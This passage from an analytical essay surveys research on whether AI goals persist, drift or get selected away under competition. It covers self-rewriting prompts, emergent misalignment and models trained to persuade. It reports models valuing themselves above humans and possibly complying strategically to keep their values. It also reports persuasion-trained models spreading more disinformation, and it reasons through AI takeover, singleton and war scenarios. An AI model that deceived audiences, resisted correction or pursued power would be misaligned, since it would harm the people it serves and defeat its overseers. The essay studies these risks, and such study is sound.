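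They then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If $x$ has an average of 1, the other option has an average of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76 percent of the time. The better one set of numbers predicts all of a model's choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

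Larger models had more coherent preferences. If a model chose by coin toss, its preferences would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent. This fits Taylor's argument that more intelligent agents will have more orderly preferences. Some models also had preferences that no developer would have wanted. For example, Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued themselves above humans. If these preferences are values, they are accidental non-standard values.

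Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit to a fixed list of choices shows that much. If a model prefers a pet parrot to a free lunch, and talking makes a parrot better, the model should also prefer a talking parrot to the lunch. The researchers took 100 statements from the earlier list, added three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if improving the statement never made the model less likely to choose it.

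With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 percent of the comparisons, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 percent. When the models reasoned before answering, they passed 58.6 and 74.3 percent, respectively. The test is strict because a single dip from 50 to 48 percent counts as a failure, but it is lenient in one way, since a model that always rejected a statement, however good it became, would pass. Another language model had confirmed which versions were better, so a model with strange but consistent preferences could fail by disagreeing with it. The smaller model's higher scores weaken the claim that coherence increases with scale, but the results don't show that the models lack stable values.

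A final goal should also affect what an agent does. A paperclip maximizer would presumably write a better essay if the prize were a million paperclips. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for a similar effect in seven models. They first repeated the forced choices from the earlier work, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices, so that part replicated well. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. A panel of language models compared work done for a high-ranked outcome with work done for a low-ranked one, without knowing which was which. The work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the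 comparisons that had a winner, about what chance would give.

The models had room to do better, since work they produced when urged to try hard beat their ordinary work 76.8 percent of the time. The prize also had some effect. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work beat work with no stated prize only 40.5 percent of the time. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so this result may reflect a trained aversion to harm rather than a ranking of outcomes. The models might also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Still, a consistent ranking is weak evidence of a goal if a model works no harder for the outcomes it ranks highest than for those it ranks lowest.

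*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences among countries shift with the deployment context. A ranking that changes with the job is unlikely to be a final goal, though people also answer differently at work and at home.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on self-modification. Stroganov let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Every run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished.

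Each model ran three times in each of three modes, for 54 runs in all, normally with a limit of 20 rewrites per run. In "freedom" mode the model had no assigned task, in "happiness" mode it had to make itself happier, and in "improvement" mode it had to make itself better, however it interpreted that.

| Model | Runs it chose to stop | Average number of rewrites (range) | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
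| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 (1–10) | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 (1–7) | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 (6–20) | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 (3–20) | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 (4–20) | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 (2–20) | 3.6% |

The averages count one much longer GPT-4o run as 20 rewrites. The model mattered more than the mode, although models stopped more often in freedom mode (15 of 18 runs) than in happiness mode (9) or improvement mode (7). Each model had only three runs in each mode, so one different outcome would change its rate in that mode by 33 percentage points.

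The Claude models' usual explanation for stopping was that their tests had shown no need for further changes. That reason doesn't involve protecting a goal. An agent of the kind Omohundro described would refuse a change because it would harm the agent's present goal, but it might keep rewriting everything else.

The prompts in most of each model's runs included clarity, curiosity and honesty as values, starting with the first rewrite. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's improvement runs to 101 rewrites and reports that these values lasted throughout, although about 30 percent of the distinct words in a typical new prompt were not in the previous one. None of the models adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value.

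He stresses that these findings concern the prompts' vocabulary, not the models' behaviour. A language model classified the values in each run's first and last prompts, and a keyword search covered the prompts in between. GPT-4o rarely wrote "honest", so words such as "accurate" and "transparent" counted as references to honesty. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all the keywords for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, though it hadn't necessarily lost that value. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness, but the model reported that its tests showed no loss of ability compared with the previous, 50-word version.

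A model's words can change while its behaviour stays the same, so Stroganov generated answers under an old prompt and its replacement and had the same model judge them blind. In all 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons, the verdict depended on which answer came first, so the model couldn't reliably tell them apart. GPT-5.1 chose the old prompt's answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new prompt's in only 3, even though it had kept adopting changes to the prompt.

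This matters for the theory of goal preservation, which assumes that an agent knows what its rewrites will do. The models wrote 631 notes in improvement mode and never considered in them that a difference between two test answers might be due to chance. Tětek and colleagues showed how an agent's small misjudgements can accumulate, and present models clearly misjudge their own revisions. But GPT-5.1's mistakes mostly made its answers wordier, which lowered their quality but is not evidence of a new goal.

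The stable vocabulary also has a simple explanation. The same trained network wrote all the prompts in a run, and nobody changed its weights. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than those of any other model. If the weights supply the values, a model can lose a value from its prompt and later write it back in. Keeping the weights fixed is a little like the safeguard Finnveden and colleagues propose, which is to go back to a copy of the original mind for important decisions.

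For example, in one of its happiness runs, Gemini-3 Pro called itself the Prism, then the Gardener, the Resonator and the Weaver, and each new character explained what was wrong with the last. Comparing two neighbouring prompts would have shown drift, but over 20 rewrites the model mostly cycled through the same characters, with the main ones returning every four or five rewrites.

Two of the models Stroganov tested were Claude models. A Claude model also did much of the sorting, and Claude helped write the paper, as he discloses, so independent checks would help.

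Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift more directly while Qwen3-8B, a small model, repeatedly revised its work on 189 tasks. Their index combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of the model's output, so it can rise when an answer has only improved. The paper gives both 27.5 and 91.5 percent as the share of tasks on which the process settled down, and neither figure measures whether the model's values changed.

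### Values in a coding agent's instructions

A statement of values can affect what an agent builds, even if the agent didn't write it. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. The model kept its code and notes between sessions but had no other memory. Before each session it read a short statement based on one of four types of value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. For example, the openness statement favoured bold changes over small adjustments, while the conservation statement favoured methods that had already worked. One control group read no statement, and another read irrelevant text of about the same length.

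The agents worked on six tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing the game 2048, with ten runs for each combination of task and statement. To compare two groups, Liang and colleagues used Cliff's delta, the chance that a run from the first group outscores one from the second, minus the chance of the reverse:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

A delta of 1 means that every run in the first group beat every run in the second, and 0 means that neither group had an advantage. These are the results over all six tasks, compared with agents that had no values:

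| Statement | δ | p |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Irrelevant text | −0.06 | 0.355 |

The p-value is the share of random relabellings of the runs that give a difference in average score at least as large as the observed one, so a small value means chance is an unlikely explanation. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.38 means that an openness run would score higher than a comparison run in 69 percent of pairs.

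The contrast was greatest on a polygon-drawing problem from ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems. All ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs. The openness programs averaged 1,771 lines of code and the conservation programs 395, and the two groups used different search methods. In the game 2048, the differences between the groups were much larger when agents could rewrite the whole program than when they could only tune a fixed one. So values seem to matter more when an agent has more choices, and a superintelligence would have far more choices than these agents did.

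None of this tests whether the agent would have kept its values, because the software restored the statement before every session. It does show how a value can leave traces in the code an agent writes. On ALE-Bench, Liang and colleagues compared each program with the five most similar ones. Agents with the same statement had written 20 percent of those after the first session and 33 percent after the last. If an agent with different values inherited that code and built on it, the earlier values would continue to have effects after they had been replaced.

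In a further experiment on ALE-Bench, the agents could edit their value statements and carry the changes forward. The six groups' average scores ranged from 511,544 to 571,927 with fixed values, a gap of about 60,000 points, and from 536,851 to 557,242 with editable values, a gap of about 20,000. The openness group did worse with editable values than with fixed ones, and the conservation group did better.

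The agents' scores can't establish that their values converged. Two students may get the same mark in mathematics even if one works hard because she loves the subject and the other because he is afraid of failing. In a preliminary reading, the revised statements had grown to several times their original length and were mostly about the task. Advice about drawing polygons could have displaced Schwartz's values without making the agents agree about anything else. Testing this would require giving the revised statements to agents on an unrelated task, which Liang and colleagues didn't do.

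The gap would probably have narrowed somewhat even if nothing had changed, because groups that come first and last partly by luck tend to finish nearer the middle next time. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since openness also clearly beat conservation on several other tasks. The wording of a statement also matters. When the researchers rewrote the openness statement as strict rules with the same priorities, the average score fell from 571,927 to 559,659, perhaps partly because the rules were longer. An agent that edits its values may therefore change its performance just by rephrasing them.

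### Values in the weights

Training can change a model much more deeply than a new prompt can. In the 2025 paper "Emergent Misalignment", Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of code with hidden security flaws. After this narrow training, the models began to misbehave on questions that had nothing to do with code, although the examples contained no instruction to do so.

This is value drift in the sense that matters here. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) find that the damage is broad but varies greatly between questions. A model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted where it would do badly afterwards, so the earlier model still influenced the result. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less damage elsewhere.

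Deliberate training can change values too. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered. An unwanted preference in a model is therefore not necessarily permanent.

A trait can also pass from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model with a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls, generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point, and it disappeared when they came from different families. So if a model with a strange preference produced training data for its successor, the preference might survive without any plan to preserve it, and people who read the data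 might see nothing wrong. But the owl preference was only a tendency to favor owls when asked about animals, which is far weaker than a goal that overrides all others.

People with access to a model's weights can even change its behaviour without further training. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) added one pattern to the internal activity of Llama 3.3, whose weights are public, and raised the rate of one kind of response from 0 to 86 percent.

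Some models do resist pressure in conversation. When the same study told six models to keep ethical considerations out of their reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 objected or refused on 25 of 100 items and GPT-5 on 21. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so once, and the other three never did. But training can change a model's values without its agreement, even if the model resists instructions to set them aside. A model may also comply strategically to keep its values, and Jalal-Kamali cites earlier evidence that surface compliance and underlying disposition can differ.

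### Stability without protection

The stated values of present models seem fairly robust when the models rewrite their own instructions, but much less robust when people retrain them. The best evidence for stability comes from models whose weights stayed fixed, while the best evidence for drift comes from retrained models. These findings are compatible, because a value may survive a hundred rewrites of a prompt and then disappear after an afternoon of training on something else.

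Neither finding is much evidence for or against the theoretical argument for goal preservation. The models in Stroganov's experiment kept writing about honesty, but nothing suggests that they had compared futures with and without honesty and chosen the first. Their values may have lasted because nothing in the experiment acted to change them. The studies of coherence can't distinguish stability from drift, because a model's preferences could be coherent today and just as coherent, but different, after its next update.

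Emergent misalignment shows that ordinary training can disrupt the values of a well-behaved assistant, but it isn't direct evidence about strange goals either. Training might not disrupt a paperclip goal as easily. Human writing is full of honesty and curiosity, so a language model has many sources from which to recover those values, but hardly any from which to recover the goal of making paperclips. On the other hand, a developer would notice rudeness in an assistant much sooner than a slightly excessive interest in paperclips.

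A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would train a model to hold an odd goal, then train it on unrelated work, and check after each stage whether it pursued the goal when it had a real chance to. If the goal faded, the model might have been too weak to protect it, and a superintelligence might do better. If the goal lasted, that would show that an odd goal can survive at least some training without a superintelligence to defend it.

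## Does competition remove strange goals?

A goal can survive learning and self-modification and still lose nearly all its influence, because agents with other goals may grow faster. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a rival start with equal resources, and the maximizer doubles its holdings every ten years while the rival doubles its holdings every nine. After 900 years the rival owns about a thousand times as much, although the maximizer wants paperclips as much as ever. But competition has this effect only if wanting paperclips makes an agent grow more slowly, and there is a simple argument that it doesn't.

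### Copying the winner

A patient paperclip maximizer can wait until it has nothing left to gain by growing before it turns everything into paperclips. Until then, it can build the same power stations, computers, rockets and defences as its most successful rival, so the two would behave identically and neither would have an advantage.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states a version of this idea about people. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. Christiano wanted to know whether people with AI helpers could keep up with something like a paperclip maximizer. If they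 can, and the reason is that goals make no difference to growth, then the maximizer can also keep up with everyone else.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, because an extra move never hurts. The proof works because both players have the same moves available and the same aim. Rival AIs may differ in both respects, and Christiano offered his version as a premise for other arguments, not as a theorem.

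The argument from copying works only if four conditions hold. The agent must be able to follow the winning strategy, and the strategy must leave it with resources to use for its goal. Using those resources late must serve the goal at least as well as using them early, and the agent must still have the goal when it uses them.

Christiano accepts that anyone who cares less about the distant future will have less influence over it, but he thinks this gives unaligned AIs only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still deprive people of much of the future's value. For example, if people consumed nine tenths of their wealth and then invested the rest as skillfully as a maximizer that had consumed nothing, their wealth would grow as fast as the maximizer's, but they would always own a tenth as much.

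Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and argued that an AI helper that deferred to its user's short-term wishes would repeat the user's mistakes, while an unaligned AI would not. Christiano answered that he meant wishes such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not an instruction to start a car company. Dai thought this answer used a broad definition of short-term wishes to argue that the helper would be competitive and a narrow one to argue that it would be safe. Christiano was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

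The paperclip maximizer has none of these problems, since it is patient and has no user to defer to. Some of the other example agents are at a disadvantage. The collector has to protect a thousand particular paperclips from the start, which gives its enemies something to threaten. The future-Tuesday agent spends part of each week fighting its own plans, and the self-dulling agent deliberately stops competing. An agent with a rule against lying can't copy a rival that wins by lying, and one that has to keep fragile living things alive must spend resources on their food and air. So the structure of a goal matters more here than how strange its content is, and several of these handicaps come from goals that most people would call decent.

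### The case for selection

The opposing argument treats AIs as a population under natural selection. It has four premises.

1. AI agents will have a variety of values.
2. Agents will pass their values on, at least roughly, to their copies and successors.
3. Some values will lead agents to gain resources or multiply faster than others.
4. Competition will continue for long enough for these differences to matter.

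If all four are true, the values that help agents expand will become more common and the others rarer. The second premise doesn't require perfect goal preservation. If agents preserve their goals perfectly, selection acts on the variety that existed at the start, and imperfect preservation adds new variety.

According to the argument from copying, the third premise is false because capable agents with different goals will all choose the same strategy for as long as the race lasts. A defender of selection can answer that having a strange goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that plans to spend its resources on paperclips in the distant future has to make sure that its successors will still want to. An agent that is happy for its successors to be powerful, whatever their goals, can skip that work.

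### What a small cost does over time

In each period, let the rival's resources multiply by $g$ and the maximizer's by $(1-c)g$, where $c$ is the cost of its goal. If they start level, the maximizer's share of the total after $n$ periods is

$$s_n = \frac{(1-c)^n}{1+(1-c)^n}$$

The growth factor $g$ cancels, so the share depends only on the cost and the number of periods.

| Cost per period | Share after 100 periods | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
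|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 47.5% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 27% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |

A head start helps less than one might expect. If a maximizer's resources shrink by 1 percent per period relative to its rival's, an initial lead of nine to one lasts about 219 periods, and a lead of 999 to one lasts about 687.

These results assume that the agent loses 1 percent of its resources in every period. If it loses 1 percent only once, it keeps 49.7 percent of the total for as long as it grows at the same rate as its rival. The table also takes the 1 percent from everything the agent would otherwise have had at the end of the period. If the goal instead takes 1 percent of the growth alone, and resources would otherwise grow by 5 percent per period, the agent grows by 4.95 percent and still has about 38 percent of the total after 1,000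 periods.

Physical limits restrict how long this can go on. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{53}$ kilograms of ordinary matter, so an agent that starts with one kilogram can double its holdings only about 176 times before it has everything. A maximizer that lost 1 percent at each doubling would end up with about 15 percent of the total, which is less than half but still enough for an enormous number of paperclips. For the race to last 1,000 periods under the same limit, resources could grow by no more than about 13 percent per period, and a goal that used up 1 percent of the maximizer's resources each period would be a heavy burden.

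Expansion might also end much sooner. If it ended after 50 periods, a maximizer with a 1 percent disadvantage would have 38 percent of the resources. But running out of new resources ends the competition only if agents can hold what they have. If they can keep taking territory from each other, small advantages can accumulate indefinitely, even over a fixed stock of matter.

### Where the cost could come from

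Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that, in a long enough competition, a paperclip maximizer would lose to a rival that values capability for its own sake. In their view, "paperclip" is a concept from everyday human life, so the maximizer has to work out again what its goal means whenever its model of physics changes, as de Blanc's agent had to when its corridor grew. The rival can skip this step and keep pursuing capability, whatever physics turns out to contain.

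Translating its goal into new concepts takes the maximizer some extra work, but probably not much. It needs a new translation only after a conceptual revolution, and it can then send that translation to every factory. It can also put the work off. While it is still expanding, it needs to know a lot about energy and steel but hardly anything about the boundary between a paperclip and a loop of wire. Until it starts production, it could store its old concept of a paperclip with a note on how it used that concept.

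A fixed amount of computing also takes up a smaller share of an agent's resources as the agent grows. Suppose translation takes the same amount of computing in every period, starting at 1 percent of the maximizer's resources, and those resources roughly double each period. The share then falls to 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on. The combined loss never exceeds about 2 percent, and the maximizer keeps 49.5 percent of the total forever.

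The rival also has to translate its goal, because "capability" is no easier to define than "paperclip". Like the self-dulling agent, it may have to choose between separate abilities, for example by deciding how much skill at chess is worth one unit of skill at chemistry. This work affects the race only if it slows one agent more than the other, and nobody has measured how much it slows either.

Checking successors looks like a bigger disadvantage, because it takes time. Suppose a cautious maximizer tests each new design so thoroughly that it takes 10 percent longer to double than a careless rival does. When the rival has finished 176 doublings, the maximizer has finished 160 and owns 1/65,536 as much. If the tests delayed each doubling by only 1 percent, the maximizer would finish with 23 percent of what the two own together.

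An agent needs new tests only for new designs. It can grow by copying a design it already trusts, and if there is a best possible design, it will eventually stop needing new ones. A resource agent that never checks its successors may also produce one that doesn't value resources. Taking some care makes its descendants more like it, so selection pushes towards more stable values as well as less stable ones. The best amount of care probably depends on the surroundings. Reckless agents can be the first to take unclaimed territory, but once everything is claimed, mistakes are harder to recover from and stability may be more useful.

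### Agents that value only expansion

A clever maximizer can reduce the burden of translation and testing. But a rival that wants only to spread and consume as fast as possible might have an advantage that no amount of cleverness can remove. When it reached a new galaxy, this rival would burn all of it if that got it to the next one 1 percent sooner.

The maximizer can't fully copy this strategy. It might burn one galaxy to reach two others it would otherwise miss, because that would yield more paperclips overall. But if it burned every galaxy it reached, it would have nothing left to make paperclips from. The second requirement of the argument from copying fails because the winning strategy leaves nothing to use. The resource agent has a similar problem, at least if it wants to *hold* resources, whereas a pure expander doesn't care whether it has anything afterwards.

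This differs from an ordinary arms race. If a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer each build huge fleets out of fear of the other, both have less metal left for what they want. Both would prefer that neither had built a fleet, so they have a reason to look for an agreement. The expander has no such reason, because it doesn't regard the burning as a waste.

The size of this advantage depends on facts about space that nobody knows. If ships can get very close to the speed of light with modest amounts of fuel, burning a whole galaxy for fuel may gain an agent almost nothing. If whoever arrives first can defend a galaxy with few resources, expanders get only what they reach first. Distance favours the defender, since an attacker has to send its weapons a long way. But the most efficient structures for producing energy or computing might be large and easy to hit. The expander would be willing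 to build weapons forever, whereas every weapon the maximizer builds uses metal it wanted for paperclips.

It is also unclear where such agents would come from. One suggestion is that selection turns means into ends, because an agent that values growth for its own sake doesn't have to keep working out that growth is useful, and so can't get this wrong. Evolution did something similar when it gave people a desire for sex, but it didn't make them want as many descendants as possible, and some people live in monasteries or devote themselves to chess. After billions of years of competition, life on Earth still includes many goals that don't help it expand. A superintelligent agent that valued only expansion might compete more efficiently than any animal, but ordinary selection doesn't seem to produce agents with that single goal quickly.

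### What competition favours instead

Even if competition eliminated paperclip maximizers, the survivors might not share human values, because acting on human values also slows an agent's growth. For example, three agents might start at equal size: an expander that loses nothing to its goal, a maximizer that loses 1 percent per period, and a benevolent AI that loses 3 percent because it feeds people, keeps its promises and checks its successors carefully. After 100 periods, the expander has 71 percent of the total, the maximizer 26 percent and the benevolent AI 3 percent. The loss rates are invented, but selection acts only on the size of the losses, and "make human lives go well" is harder to translate than "make paperclips" and harder to postpone.

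Current AI systems offer some evidence about which way competitive pressure pushes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each task, El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles and tested them on another 1,024.

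A model wrote two messages about each item. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on the two messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the first model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, the trained model competed with its original version, and GPT-4o checked both models' messages for several kinds of harm.

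These results are for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points the trained model's win rate is above 50 percent. The other figures are the share of messages in which GPT-4o found the harm, before and after training.

| Task | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harm | Llama: gain | Llama: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: populism | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
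| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing gave the number of deaths as 80 instead of at least 78. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and spread less disinformation.

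Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's change from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. In the Llama run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose only 5.7 percent. After rejection fine-tuning on the sales task, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent even though its win rate barely changed.

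El and Zou also tested whether what the model had learned from an artificial audience worked on real people, and part of it did. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), which is unlikely to be chance.

Here, training selected among messages, and neither model was trying to protect a goal from that selection, so the result is little evidence about whether a maximizer would lose a race. It does support the point about direction, because rewarding models for winning made them somewhat less honest in most cases, and nothing in the process moved them back towards what the audience would have wanted on reflection.

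Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more hopeful about competition. In a December 2025 talk, he questioned the assumption that fierce competition leaves only one kind of ruthless agent. Plankton compete about as fiercely as anything can, in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet there are very many kinds of them. An organism with limited energy can't be good at everything, and each new species creates openings for others. The more common a species becomes, the more its competitors gain by specializing against it, so rare strategies tend to recover. Applied to AIs, this weakens calculations that assume a strange goal always carries the same disadvantage. A goal that puts an AI at a 1 percent disadvantage when it is common might carry no disadvantage when it is rare, so a few paperclip maximizers could survive.

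Millidge also thinks that competition created many of the values people are proudest of. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and affection, anger at cheats and a sense of justice all help to keep groups together. The basic logic is easy to calculate. Suppose two agents meet again and again. Each gets 3 per meeting if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5. Each agent cooperates until the other cheats and then cheats for good. If $\delta$ is how much an agent values the next meeting compared with this one, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

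$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The numbers could stand for money, food or paperclips. Two patient maximizers would cooperate under these conditions even if neither cared about the other.

Millidge lists six conditions for cooperation to grow into recognisable values. Agents need roughly equal power, interactions that can benefit both sides, ways to prevent cheating, memories and reputations, and good communication. They must also be unable to calculate everything. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they don't have time to work out exactly when stealing would benefit them.

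AIs may meet some of these conditions better than people do, since they could have excellent memories and perhaps read each other's minds. Other conditions look doubtful. A large gap in power would remove the stronger side's reason to cooperate, although Millidge points out that being stronger than any other single agent is far from being stronger than all the others combined. A machine that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staples have fewer opportunities to trade than two people with dozens of wants each. Very powerful AIs might also calculate in every case whether betrayal pays, and so cooperate without developing a value against it.

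Commenters on the talk pressed this last point. A child learns to ask its parents for lifts and drops the habit as soon as it can drive, and an AI could drop friendliness just as quickly once it stopped being useful. On this view, real friendship means caring about the friend and not only about the benefits of cooperation. Another commenter noted that cooperation among machines needn't include people. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would have nobody in it to benefit. These objections seem right that competition doesn't guarantee kindness to people. Millidge's examples show that it can produce kindness among creatures of similar strength who need each other, but there is little reason to expect people and superintelligences to be of similar strength for long.

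### An agent without rivals

The selection argument's fourth premise fails if one agent wins early. A singleton can keep a goal that would have ruined it in a longer competition. A paperclip maximizer that starts with a nine-to-one lead and loses 1 percent relative to its rivals each period has about 219 periods to secure a monopoly before they catch up. Once it has a monopoly, the 1 percent loss means fewer paperclips, but no rival is left to exploit it.

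*God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 Palladium essay by the magazine's editor-at-large, Wolf Tivy, argues that this escape is impossible because a singleton would break up from within, for three main reasons. First, a ruler's ideas go out of date as it changes the world, as Tivy thinks happened to the eighteenth-century American idea of liberty. Second, a large system needs specialized parts, which develop interests of their own. Armies, intelligence agencies and cities compete for resources even when they agree about ultimate values, and they have little reason to stay united without an outside enemy. Thought alone can't settle some disagreements, because the only way to compare two kinds of industry may be to build both, and each side then has something to defend. Third, he takes results such as Gödel's and Löb's theorems to suggest that no system can fully predict its own behaviour. Tivy concludes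 that civil war would follow and would destroy any value that doesn't contribute to survival.

The second reason is the most serious, because it reintroduces selection inside the singleton. Millidge's talk contains a good reply. A pharaoh who wants a larger empire has to send a general, who may decide that he should be pharaoh, and then appoint officials, who may keep the taxes. Problems like these have limited the size of every human empire. An AI can send a copy of itself, which wants the same things and can stay in constant contact. Tivy's examples all come from human institutions, whose members have wanted different things from the start. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximizer could argue about methods without any of them wanting fewer paperclips and more power.

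The third reason is weaker than it seems. An agent can keep its parts loyal without predicting everything they will do, just as a bank can catch most fraud without predicting everything its clerks will do. The Löbian obstacle affects agents that demand proof, but apparently not those that accept high probability. Tivy also points out that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, failed to design an agent whose stability they could prove. Their failure is evidence that the problem is hard for people, but not that a superintelligence couldn't solve it or manage without a proof. A singleton might well reinterpret "paperclip" as its ideas became outdated, but with no competitor it could do so slowly.

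Even so, copies can change. Millidge compares the danger to cancer, in which a cell stops serving the body and multiplies for itself. The formula for competing agents gives a rough estimate of how long the singleton has to react. If a rebellious part starts with a millionth of the singleton's resources and grows 1 percent faster per period than the rest, it needs about 1,400 periods to catch up. A singleton that inspected its parts once every hundred periods would have more than a dozen chances to notice. But if the rebellious part doubles every period while the rest doesn't grow, it catches up in 20 periods. So a singleton has to watch most closely for fast growth, which probably requires police at least as capable as anything they might have to fight.

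Policing takes resources and thought, but Häggström's reply about the Go player applies here too, because a paperclip maximizer can think hard without changing its goal. Critics of the paperclip story sometimes object that ruling forever would be a hard intellectual problem, and that an agent clever enough to solve it would outgrow paperclips. A singleton that used a tenth of its resources for policing would still turn the other nine tenths into paperclips. The methods of copying, resetting and voting that *AGI and Lock-in* describes would help it police with fewer resources.

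Distance may limit a singleton more than rebellion does. Millidge points out that a mind can't think faster than light can cross it. A mind the size of the Earth could still think at roughly human speed, but one spread around a star would need minutes for each thought. The nearest other star system is more than four light years away, so a singleton that expanded there would have to put a successor in charge and wait more than eight years for the answer to any question. For a distant galaxy, it would wait millions or billions of years. If its successors' values were likely to drift in that time, the maximizer would have to weigh the extra paperclips against the risk of creating its first rival, and it might decide not to settle the galaxy.

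## When could others tolerate such a system?

Tolerating an agent means leaving it free to pursue a goal one doesn't share. Someone who thinks old paperclips are rubbish might still let the collector keep its thousand. She can do this without approving of its goal, but it counts as tolerance only if she could stop the collector. People don't tolerate a hurricane, for example, because they can't stop it.

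Peace can last only if each side expects to do better by leaving the other alone than by attacking. What would persuade an agent of this depends on its goal.

### The price of peace

Suppose an AI would win a war against everyone else with probability 0.9, and the war would destroy a tenth of all resources. The winner takes whatever is left. A paperclip maximizer, whose utility rises in proportion to its resources, expects 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the original total from fighting, so it won't accept a smaller share. The others expect 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent, so they won't let it have more than 91. If $p$ is the AI's chance of winning and $d$ the fraction that war destroys, both sides prefer peace when the AI's share $x$ satisfies

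$$p(1-d) \;\le\; x \;\le\; 1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

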